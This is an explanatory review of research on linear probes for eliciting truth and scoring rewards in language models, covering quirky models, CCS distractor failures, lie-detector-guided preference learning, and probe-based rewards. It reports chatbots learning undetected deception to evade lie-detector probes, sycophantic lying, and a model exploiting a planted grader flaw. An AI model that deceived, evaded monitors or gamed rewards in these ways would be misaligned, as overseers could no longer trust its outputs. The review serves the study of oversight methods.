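Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a fixed wrong rule if "Bob" appears. Bob's rules resemble plausible mistakes. They made 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each pairing of eight open models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with 12 yes-or-no datasets.

| Question | What Bob's answer depends on |
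|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Whether it is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is above zero |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | Whether it appears in the accompanying passage |
| Is this review positive? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
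| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a negation |
| Did this author write this book? | Whether the author's first name is right |
| Is this sum correct? (five kinds of arithmetic) | Whether it equals the right result with the first digit raised by one |

The label errors are systematic. The models had also learned the correct answers, and the team wanted to know whether a probe could still read those answers from their activations when the prompt mentioned Bob.

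They compared seven kinds of linear probe. Three use the activations at the last token of the prompt: logistic regression, the difference of means and Fisher's discriminant. The other four use contrast pairs: logistic regression, the difference of means, CCS and the top principal component of the differences within pairs. The last two need labels only to choose the sign.

The table gives the PGR of each probe, averaged over models and datasets. A PGR of 0 corresponds to the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and a PGR of 1 to the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The middle column shows results for probes trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. The last column shows results for probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

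| Probe | Bob's prompts | Bob's prompts, harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Difference of means | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Top principal component | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than any in its training set. In the harder test, its AUC was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

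### Labelling hard questions from easy ones

These results suggest that a developer could check easy examples by hand, fit a probe to them and use its predictions as labels for examples that nobody can check. Mallen and colleagues similarly propose that a probe trained on programs that people know to be safe or vulnerable might also detect vulnerabilities in programs too complicated to review. They add that such a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different errors, which a filter must also do.

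The average hides large differences between tasks. In the harder test, the best probe recovered 92% of the gap on reviews but 40% on science questions and 49% on subtraction. On capitals and authors, the floor and ceiling were so close that the PGRs are meaningless.

"Hard" also has a narrow meaning here. It means larger numbers for arithmetic, smaller populations for cities, and higher average loss across a family of language models for the three text tasks. Most of these measures predicted the models' own accuracy only modestly, and population did not predict it. The models could also answer most of the hard questions, so the experiment doesn't cover questions that neither the model nor the labeller can answer.

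The probes owed much of their success to correct training labels. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the same final-layer activations from Bob's prompts with two sets of labels. The average AUC on hard questions was 0.86 with the correct labels but only 0.53, little better than guessing, with Bob's labels. Probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts also did not switch to the model's correct output when applied to Alice's prompts, so they had evidently learned something closer to Bob's rule. Bob is a worse source of labels than a small language model would usually be, because his answers carry almost no information about the truth on average. But the comparison shows that a probe can miss the truth if its labels follow another readable rule, even when the truth is almost as readable as in Alice's prompts.

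Both unsupervised probes did worse when the team trained them on all the data, which was large and mixed, instead of the small set of Alice's easy questions, where the model was truthful. The PGR of CCS fell from 0.54 to 0.15 and that of the top principal component from 0.54 to 0.36, even though the team used correct labels to choose the sign. Mallen and colleagues conclude from this that these methods don't benefit directly from being unsupervised.

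Varied phrasing had a similar effect. On Mistral 7B, the team replaced the single prompt format with ten or more formats chosen at random. The PGR of CCS dropped from 0.67 to −0.01, while that of logistic regression on contrast pairs dropped from 0.87 to 0.83. Style probably became more salient than truth in the mixed prompts. A probe trained on correct labels can learn to ignore style, which doesn't predict them, but an unsupervised probe has no labels to learn this from.

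Probes can also flag answers that a developer shouldn't trust. The team recorded the probe's output at every layer for each of Alice's easy questions, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the resulting vectors, and measured how far each hard question fell from it. This method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of up to 0.95, without any examples of untruthful answers. The detector was probably responding at least partly to the model's behaviour rather than only to Bob's name, because it did worse on the three tasks where the two characters' answers were hard to tell apart. A developer could use a detector like this to drop suspicious labels, although nobody seems to have tested it on ordinary weak labels.

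### When correct labels fit two features

Every label in Alice's prompts is correct and also matches the model's output, so a probe that predicts the output fits these labels as well as one that tracks the truth. The two differ only when Bob appears. The probes mostly tracked the truth in the middle layers but sometimes followed the output in later ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer had an AUC of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5, they used the earliest layer with at least 0.88. This rule needs labels only from Alice's prompts, but it depends on the truth appearing in earlier layers than the output does.

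*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same ambiguity. A truth probe fitted only in contexts where the model complies with its instructions cannot distinguish truth from the prescribed answer, so it can fail elsewhere even though the truth remains linearly recoverable. Mallen and colleagues mention a worse possibility, in which a model always uses a process that doesn't track the truth but happens to give correct answers wherever people can check. The trusted labels would then all be correct but still wouldn't determine the probe's direction.

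Negation gives a simpler example. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on negated versions. The probes were almost perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, their AUC on negated statements was about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early probes may have detected whether the words in a statement belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do. A plain statement that pairs such words, like "Paris is in France", is true, but its negation is false.

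*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* traces this criticism to earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann, and responds by giving priority to probes' transfer to new data over their performance on data like their training set. Cross-validation, which tests probes on held-out examples from the same source, would not have revealed any problem with the probes at layer 4.

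Two other studies found that a probe's training data limit what it can detect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, and each probe transferred well to the other four types. None of them detected sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another unusual kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five types, well below chance. Probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the other types in pretrained models than in chat models, which is a reason to fit probes before a model is trained further. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluated eight earlier linear probes on a dataset of personas that contradict the facts, and found that the mix of training data affects how well a probe separates the intended concept from spurious ones. Trusted labels are therefore most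 useful on examples where truth differs from the features a probe is likely to learn instead, such as negated statements or false claims that a user endorses.

### Bananas, sheds and an opinionated Alice

Without labels, a probe is even more likely to pick up the most prominent feature. Burns, Ye and colleagues described truth as a salient feature because CCS often worked even with very few unlabelled pairs. Farquhar and colleagues tested this claim in 2023 by adding features of their own.

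They first added one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt in a task about film reviews. They trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and also tried two standard methods that look for the main direction or clusters in the activations. All the methods had classified the original reviews well, but with the extra words their accuracy fell to chance (50%). The two standard methods predicted the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

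A more realistic version included an opinion from a character, Alice, who was this time no more accurate than chance. The probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another version, the prompt never gave her opinion on the text in question, but its examples showed that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The two standard methods were robust to this distraction.

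Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may not have represented Alice's opinion. A feature for whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match would explain the second result equally well, though in either case the probes had found something other than the sentiment. Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the truth could still be read from the activations. In a discussion of the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave a probability of over 95% that CCS would not be directly helpful for alignment, and 70% that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general would not be.

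### Harder tests in 2026

Inserted words are artificial, and a defender of these methods could argue that real data rarely contain such obvious distractions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used more natural features and a wider range of methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They assumed that a developer has a pretrained model, unlabelled examples of the real task and correct labels for a much easier task, which was to judge whether one number is larger than another.

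In one set of tests, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. The experimenters gave one solution, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a professor in the prompt endorsed that solution's answer, less than 5 when the solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when its grammatical tense was changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the losses reflect how salient each feature is to the model, although they did not measure salience separately.

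Two other datasets naturally contain competing features. One consists of political statements, which a method can sort by accuracy or political leaning. The other consists of news comments, which it can sort by sexual explicitness or toxicity. In each case, the prompt specified the first property. A third dataset tests whether methods can rank malicious sequences of computer commands below safe ones when at least 99% of the training examples are safe. The table shows each technique's results.

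| Technique | Probe on activations? | Correct labels used | Political statements | News comments | Malicious commands, best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompting with the model's own answers | No | None | Leaning | Explicitness | At most 0.75 |
| CCS | Yes | None | Leaning | Toxicity or both equally | At most 0.75 |
| Top principal component | Yes | None | Leaning | Toxicity or both equally | At most 0.75 |
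| Probe trained on the easy task | Yes | Easy task | Leaning | Toxicity or both equally | 0.87 |
| CCS combined with the easy task | Yes | Easy task | Leaning | Toxicity or both equally | At most 0.75 |
| Ensemble of random probes | Yes | None or easy task | Leaning | Toxicity or both equally | At most 0.75 |
| Ensemble of principal components | Yes | None or easy task | Not mainly leaning | Toxicity or both equally | At most 0.75 |

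A probe trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing numbers, detected malicious commands with an AUC of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 in the 8B version. Yet the same kind of probe followed political leaning when the prompt asked for accuracy. Comparisons of numbers contain no politics, so training on them does not penalise a direction that also responds to politics. Mallen and colleagues took their easy questions from the same task as the hard ones, which may be why their probes transferred better.

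In the commands dataset, a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. Because of this flaw, any probe could score higher by recognising the weaker model's style. Sequence length was similar in both classes, but Canavan and colleagues' post about the study, *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, lists length among the features that distracted unsupervised methods even when the training set was balanced.

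None of these tests fitted a probe to weak labels. Such labels would help if the supervisor's errors were unrelated to the salient feature, because a linear probe would then ignore that feature. But if a reviewer tends to believe professors, or to trust statements from one political side, their errors correlate with a salient feature, and a strong penalty amplifies that correlation. Even a small bias of this kind in good labels can make the probe much less accurate. In the earlier example with truth and a heuristic, a supervisor that gives the heuristic only a fifth as much weight as the truth produces labels that are 94% accurate. If the heuristic has sixteen times the variance of truth in the activations, a very strong penalty lowers the probe's accuracy to 60%.

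### Imbalanced data and questions without answers

Imbalanced data are a particular problem for CCS because it subtracts the average "Yes" and "No" activations before training. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so the subtraction should also remove much of the difference between true and false. On maths solutions, CCS and the top principal component did much worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all the solutions were incorrect, both methods did as well as on balanced data or better, even though the subtraction should have hurt them there too. Perhaps incorrect solutions vary more in how clearly the model represents them as wrong.

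Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method should be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions. They measured this by

$$
\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}
$$

where $G$ is the set of scores for maths solutions and $X$ is an equal mixture of maths and political scores. If half the maths scores are 1, half are −1 and every political score is 0, the measure is 1. If the political scores are also split between 1 and −1, it is 0.5. Every method that lacked correct labels for the task stayed below 0.6, although some ranked the maths solutions with an AUC above 0.8.

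The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to separate maths from politics, and repeated prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal opinions as correct. Probe relabelling may therefore replace a weak label of about 0.5, where uncertainty was appropriate, with a confident prediction. A filter based on disagreement would have a milder problem, since a label of 0.5 can't differ from any prediction by more than 0.5.

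### How far ensembles helped

If the most salient direction is the wrong one, a combination of many directions might still include the right one. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles from 128 or 256 random probes, or from as many principal components, and weighted the members in two ways. Consensus weighting, which needs no labels, adds probes one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. The other method gives each probe a weight that grows exponentially with its AUC on the easy task, so a probe with an AUC of 0.8 gets about seven times the weight of one with 0.6.

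Ensembles of principal components were the only technique that avoided picking up political leaning on the political statements, but they didn't help with the news comments. A distracting feature that affects many directions can still win an ensemble's vote. The easy task can exclude a distracting direction only if that direction performs badly on the task.

The team also tried to correct for salience by rescaling the probes in an ensemble so that their scores all had the same variance. This made performance worse when the prompt included the professor's opinion. The high-variance directions must have contained useful information as well as the distraction, so suppressing salience indiscriminately isn't a solution. Cluster-norm, which normalises groups of similar activations separately to reduce the effect of irrelevant features, made no appreciable difference.

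### A preference that only labels can convey

A property may also fail to stand out because nothing leads the model to connect it with the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a case to find the limits of its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM uses the model's outputs, not probes. It searches for a set of labels that lets the pretrained model predict each label from all the others and that avoids simple contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same maths problem as correct.

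The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, it picks an example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the existing ones. After repairing any contradictions, it keeps the new label if the overall score improves, and sometimes even if it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. With Llama 3.1 models, training on these labels gave nearly the same accuracy as training on correct ones:

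| Task | CCS | ICM | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |

The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better of the two signs, so a developer without labels could expect less.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues then imagined a person who prefers poems about the sun. They had another model write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun", and they labelled that poem as better. The task description asked only which poem was better. Nothing in the poems or the description reveals this preference, so the task was impossible by design, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

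A probe trained on labels would probably do well on this task. A language model's activations presumably encode linearly whether a text contains the word "sun", and even labels with many random errors would be enough to identify that feature. Nobody has run this version of the test, but it would isolate what weak labels can add. The person's labels would identify which of many readable features matters, even if the model detects the word much more reliably than the person does.

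## Probes fitted to better labels as a source of preferences and rewards

Labels specify which of many readable features a probe should use, so more reliable labels should help it more than a better penalty or $k$. EleutherAI's probes were trained on a weak supervisor's labels, which included mistakes. In the systems below, a probe learns from a more reliable source, such as an expert or a larger model with web search, and then scores far more text than that source could cheaply check. The probe doesn't have to correct its training labels, but it must generalise well from them, and its scores must stay accurate while another model trains on them.

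### A lie detector that decides who labels

Developers often train chatbots on preferences. A labeller compares two replies to the same prompt, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. If the labeller can't spot a lie and the lie is the more pleasant reply, training rewards lying. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a method that uses a probe to decide which replies need a better labeller:

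1. A reliable labeller marks a small share of the replies as truthful or deceptive. In the study this was 5% of a dataset of 65,000 examples, or roughly 3,000.
2. The developer fits a logistic probe to these labels, using the model's activations at the middle layer and the last token of the reply.
3. The probe scores the remaining replies. Those it flags go to the reliable labeller, and the rest go to a weak supervisor.
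4. The two labellers' verdicts become preferences, and the chatbot trains on them.

Each example has a prompt that contains an awkward fact, followed by a question about it and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. A reply counts as deceptive if it contradicts the prompt. In one example, the prompt reports that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently.

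No people took part in the labelling. A formula stands in for both labellers and gives each reply a reward: 2 for a lie the probe misses, 1 for a truthful reply and −1 for a lie the probe flags. The truthful reply, with reward $R_t$, wins against the lie, with reward $R_d$, with probability

$$
\frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t}+e^{R_d}}
$$

The weak supervisor rates a lie above the truth 73% of the time when the probe misses the lie, but only 12% of the time when the probe flags it, so the label errors are partly systematic. If the probe catches 60% of lies, 4,000 of every 10,000 pairs contain a missed lie, compared with 100 if it catches 99%. Four thousand pairs are plenty for a model to learn what missed lies have in common.

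### From 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) ran the method on Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and on Qwen3 models up to 32 billion. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies and trained a *reward model*, which learns to give preferred replies higher scores. They then used reinforcement learning to make the fine-tuned model more likely to write high-scoring replies, while limiting how far it could move from its starting point. They used the probe only for labelling.

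GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' replies to new prompts were deceptive. With a probe that catches 99% of lies, the share of replies that were deceptive but undetected fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for the largest. The trend holds for detection rates of 80% and above even without the 405-billion-parameter model, which the team ran only a few times. Some of the 14% may be judging error, since GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91% of the time in Cundy and Gleave's check.

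Better detection explains only part of the trend, because the probes were already very good on small models, with an AUC above 0.98 at every size. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the final rate of undetected deception depended, usually to a similar degree, on how strongly the reward model preferred missed lies to honest replies and how deceptive the chatbot was before reinforcement learning. At lower detection rates, larger reward models learned the preference for missed lies better, which should have increased undetected deception. But larger chatbots were less deceptive to begin with, which more than offset this. The fall from 34% to 14% is therefore encouraging for the procedure as a whole, but weaker evidence that probe-guided labels improve with scale.

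A model trained against a probe may learn to satisfy the probe without adopting the intended behaviour. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, honest outcomes were more likely when the probe detected more lies, when training kept the model closer to its starting point, and when the model tried fewer new replies. Some reinforcement learning runs ended with more than 85% of replies deceptive. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on fixed pairs of replies and doesn't try new ones, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

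### Removing the reliable labeller

The method still needs the reliable labeller for every flagged reply. A variant, SOLiD-Defer, avoids this by rejecting flagged replies outright. A truthful reply that the probe flags by mistake then gets a reward of −1, the same as a flagged lie. The table shows how often the truthful reply wins under each version.

| Lie | Truthful reply | With reliable labeller | Without |
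|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | 88% | 88% |
| Flagged | Flagged | 88% | 50% |
| Missed | Not flagged | 27% | 27% |
| Missed | Flagged | 27% | 5% |

At detection rates of 90% or more, Hollinsworth and colleagues found about 10–20% undetected deception with either version. The version without a labeller's check still worked when the probe wrongly flagged up to about half of truthful replies. The table suggests that this is because the preferences, though noisier, still favour truthful replies. If a probe catches 99% of lies, flags half of truthful replies and makes these errors independently, the truthful reply wins about 68% of the time, compared with 87% when a reliable labeller checks the flags.

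This tolerance probably depends on every pair in the experiment containing exactly one lie. Real preference data mostly compare replies that are both honest. If the probe wrongly flags one of two honest replies, the cheaper variant ranks the other one higher 88% of the time, so the chatbot would learn to avoid whatever triggers false alarms. If the probe tends to flag hesitant replies, for example, the chatbot would learn to sound more certain. Hollinsworth and colleagues list the artificial pairing as a limitation.

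The variant also still needs trusted labels to train the probe. The reliable labeller does all of its labelling at the start, before anyone knows which replies the chatbot will produce.

### False alarms on new data

For models above 1 billion parameters, the probe caught 90% of lies and flagged fewer than 3% of truthful replies when its training data resembled the replies it had to label. The false-alarm rate rose sharply when the two differed.

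Other models had written the replies in the original dataset. When the team replaced these with the chatbot's own replies without retraining the probe, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful replies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at high detection rates. The two sets of replies covered the same subjects and differed mainly in length and style. Adding the model's own replies to the probe's training data largely solved the problem for the 70-billion-parameter model at detection rates up to 90%.

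Probes trained on other datasets had similar trouble. One set contained 1,000 examples in which prompts put varying pressure on a model to lie, and another contained 612 simple factual statements. These probes transferred reasonably well to Llama, though they raised more false alarms than a probe trained on matching data. On Qwen, probes trained on the first set flagged over 30% of truthful replies at the threshold that caught 90% of lies. Undetected deception stayed close to its original level because the experimenters set each threshold to catch a given share of lies, so a less accurate probe raised more false alarms instead of missing more lies.

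False alarms matter more outside the experiment, where lies are rarer. Suppose 500 of 10,000 replies are deceptive and the probe catches 450 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the reliable labeller also has to read 285 truthful replies. With a rate of 30%, that number rises to 2,850, and only about one flagged reply in seven is a lie. The probe then doesn't save much of the labeller's time, and rejecting flagged replies outright would discard 30% of the truthful ones.

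### Probe scores as rewards for correcting false claims

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used probe scores directly as rewards. They wanted Google's Gemma 3 12B, an open chat model, to make fewer false claims in long answers and to correct the ones it made. Checking each claim with web search is too expensive to do millions of times during reinforcement learning, so they trained probes to predict the result of the check.

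The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. Gemma wrote long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini picked out nearly 5 million claims from these answers and checked each one twice using web search. It found that 65% had support and 23% did not. The rest had too little evidence or received conflicting verdicts.

For each unsupported claim, Gemma then saw that a grader had flagged it and decided whether to keep it, retract it or correct it. Gemini graded the results. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right claim. Four probes learned from these data:

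- The localisation probe finds where each factual claim begins and ends.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error.
- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right claim.

The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the other three are *attention probes*, which learn how much weight to give each token before combining the tokens' activations. None of the four is a linear probe of the kind discussed so far. They also had far more labels than probes usually get. The correction probe learned from 489,260 graded examples and the retraction probe from 138,498.

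During reinforcement learning, Gemma writes an answer and the first two probes scan it for claims that are likely false. For each claim that the classification probe scores at 0.7 or higher, Gemma writes 32 responses. The reward for a correction is the correction probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. The reward for a retraction is at most about 0.62, because correcting an error is harder and more useful than withdrawing it. The training program also adjusts the retraction reward to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40. A copy of the original Gemma checks that responses are readable and specific, and those that fail receive no reward or a small penalty. Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

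All the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its activations. After training, the correction and retraction probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues' main result is a 58% reduction in false claims compared with the original Gemma on 999 held-out questions. Most of the reduction depends on running the probes while the model is answering. When the classification probe flags a claim, the program inserts the model's correction or retraction into the answer, and the model continues from there. The table averages the three training runs they report.

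| Set-up | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with interventions inserted | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, not counting errors that the interventions resolve | 7.4 | 58% |

Training alone therefore accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 35 come from the effect of the inserted text on the rest of the answer. After an admission of error, the model makes fewer false claims, partly because it no longer builds on the original mistake. The remaining 13 points come from errors that the interventions correct or withdraw, minus the correct claims they spoil.

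The inserted text helps even without training. With the same probes and interventions, the original Gemma made 31% fewer false claims than the plain model. This is a fairer baseline than the plain model, and reinforcement learning improves on it by 27 points. For each flagged claim, the full system also chooses among 32 candidate responses by majority vote and probe score, but this adds little more than a point.

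The paper also compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the data used to train the correction and retraction probes. The fine-tuned model made 39% fewer false claims when combined with the detection probes and inserted interventions, but without them it made as many as the original model. The comparison is useful because both methods start from the same labels, although it rests on a single run. Training a probe on the labels and using it as a reward worked better than imitating the labelled examples, perhaps because the probe could also score the millions of new responses the model generated during training.

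After training, the model kept almost none of the correct claims that the classification probe wrongly flagged, whereas the original model kept between 29% and 44% of them. This was a side effect of the reward rule, which never rewarded keeping a claim. The correction and retraction probes couldn't have prevented it, since they were trained only on claims that Gemini considered false. On average, the trained system spoiled about 0.9 correct claims per answer and resolved about 3.1 false ones. This is still a net improvement, but it would shrink on data where the classification probe wrongly flagged more claims.

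Gemini supplied the labels and scored the final answers, using much the same prompts. If it is consistently wrong about some kind of claim, the probes learn the mistake and the evaluation counts it as a success. The authors checked over 500 random examples by hand, which makes large errors of this kind less likely. They also found no sign that the model had become vaguer. On its own, it made as many claims per answer as before, and its results on standard benchmarks hardly changed. About 3% of answers with inserted interventions went badly wrong. In one, the model wrongly said it had never heard of the court case it was discussing, then kept retracting everything it wrote about the case.

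### What the probes cost

Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards cost $3,818 over the first 300 training steps, compared with at least $344,064 if Gemini had graded every response with web search. They therefore claim that the probes are about 90 times cheaper. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, gives a cost of roughly $2,500 for the entire training run, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure.

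Neither figure includes the cost of the probes' training labels. Gemini used web search to grade about 659,000 corrections and retractions. At the paper's price of $35 per thousand searches, and assuming one search each, this would cost about $23,000. Including it reduces the cost advantage from 90 times to about 13 times for a first training run. A later run could reuse the probes and avoid most of this cost.

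### Rubric judgements from 3,766 labels

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer labels in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as "states the correct unit" or "explains why the reaction stops". A judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Developers usually need a large language model as the judge, because smaller ones are unreliable when they have to write out a verdict.

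The team tested whether a small model's activations contain better judgements than its written answers. They gave Qwen3-1.7B a question, a response and one criterion, and fitted a linear probe to the activation at the last token, with GPT-4o's verdicts as labels. On science questions, the probe had a macro-F1 of 0.835. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into a score for each verdict and averages the two scores, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. The model's written verdicts scored 0.443, and comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave 0.449.

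For reinforcement learning, they fitted the probe to 500 responses with 3,766 verdicts, which cost about $2.43 in total. They then trained a separate model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using the probe's probabilities as rewards. Its average score on new questions, as graded by GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with rewards from an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts gave a score of 0.594 and used 10.7 times as much judging time. The whole training run with that model as judge took only 1.26 times as long, because many judgements ran in parallel and the other training steps took time with either judge.

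More accurate probes did not always produce better rewards. The table shows how often each judge agreed with GPT-4o on a fixed set of responses, and the score of the model trained on that judge's rewards. The probes in the agreement test had more training labels than the probes used for rewards.

| Judge | Agreement (macro-F1) | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
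| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 8-billion-parameter probe agreed best with GPT-4o but gave the worst trained model. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly the same extreme score. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same question, so it learns little when they all score close to 1. A threshold-based measure like macro-F1 doesn't detect this problem. Most of the experiments in earlier sections chose a probe by its accuracy on held-out labels, which would have selected the worst reward here.

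The written-verdict baseline is rather weak, with a macro-F1 of 0.609. The main comparison also has no model trained on GPT-4o's own verdicts, the equivalent of a strong ceiling, so we can't tell how much performance was lost by using the probe's labels instead. But the improvement doesn't seem to appear only in GPT-4o's judgments. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 72 of 100 questions. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, although the trained model's results varied by several points between runs.

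As with the lie detectors, the probe was less accurate on other data. On responses written by different models, its macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. In a separate test, a probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical rubrics. Both losses are moderate, and on the other models' responses the probe still did far better than the small model's written verdicts, which scored 0.394.

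### How many reliable labels, and of what kinds

These studies use from a few thousand to several million labels, and the smaller amounts seem to be enough for a linear probe. Xie and colleagues' probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.767 with labels from only 50 questions, 0.805 with 100 questions, and 0.834 with 1,000.

Checkervarty (2026) measured this more systematically in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. He trained probes on 10 to 590 artificial conversations to recognise three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The probes typically made half of their total improvement within 22 examples for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but needed 164 for following instructions.

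The difference had more to do with how well training on one kind of conversation carried over to others than with how hard each property was to recognise. For each property, 7 to 11 examples of one kind of conversation usually produced half of the improvement on that kind. But a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation could recognise the others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98, while the equivalent AUC for following instructions was 0.80. A reply can fail to follow an instruction in many ways, such as refusing without reason, drifting off the subject or contradicting a source, and learning to recognise one of these helps only partly with the rest.

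A developer with a few hundred trusted labels should therefore spread them over the kinds of data the probe will have to label, especially if the property takes many forms. The developer can check for this before training by fitting a probe to each kind of data and testing it on the others. Lying may take many forms, given how many false alarms the lie detectors produced on unfamiliar data. But no fixed set of labels can cover everything, because the model changes during training and begins to write text unlike the text the probe learned from. New trusted labels for the model's latest outputs would show whether the probe was still accurate.

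### When reading the output is enough

A probe is worth using only if it provides something that a simpler check of the output doesn't. In an arithmetic experiment from 2026, a language model with half a billion parameters learned to exploit a flaw that the experimenter had planted in the program that graded its answers. A linear probe distinguished answers that exploited the flaw from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing each answer with a number in the prompt made no mistakes. The probe was also barely better than chance before the model began to write, so it gave no useful early warning.

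The experimenter ran each experiment once, on one small model and an artificial task, and used the probe only for detection. Still, the result should hold quite generally for tasks where a program can work out the right answer. But such a program can also supply the reward, so a probe would add nothing.

Most questions about factual accuracy or the quality of an explanation have no such program, so the relevant comparison is with a language model that reads the text. Xie and colleagues made this comparison with models of the same size, and the probe did clearly better. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma score its own corrections and retractions. When the untrained model produced 256 candidates for each false claim and the probes chose among them, about 34% of the chosen responses resolved the error, compared with 22% when Gemma chose. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's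 own scores had increased false claims. Both studies suggest that a model's activations can contain judgements that its written answers don't convey. The lie-detector experiments are less informative on this point, because Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test any detector that reads only the text. A careful reader of the prompt and reply could recognise every lie in their data.

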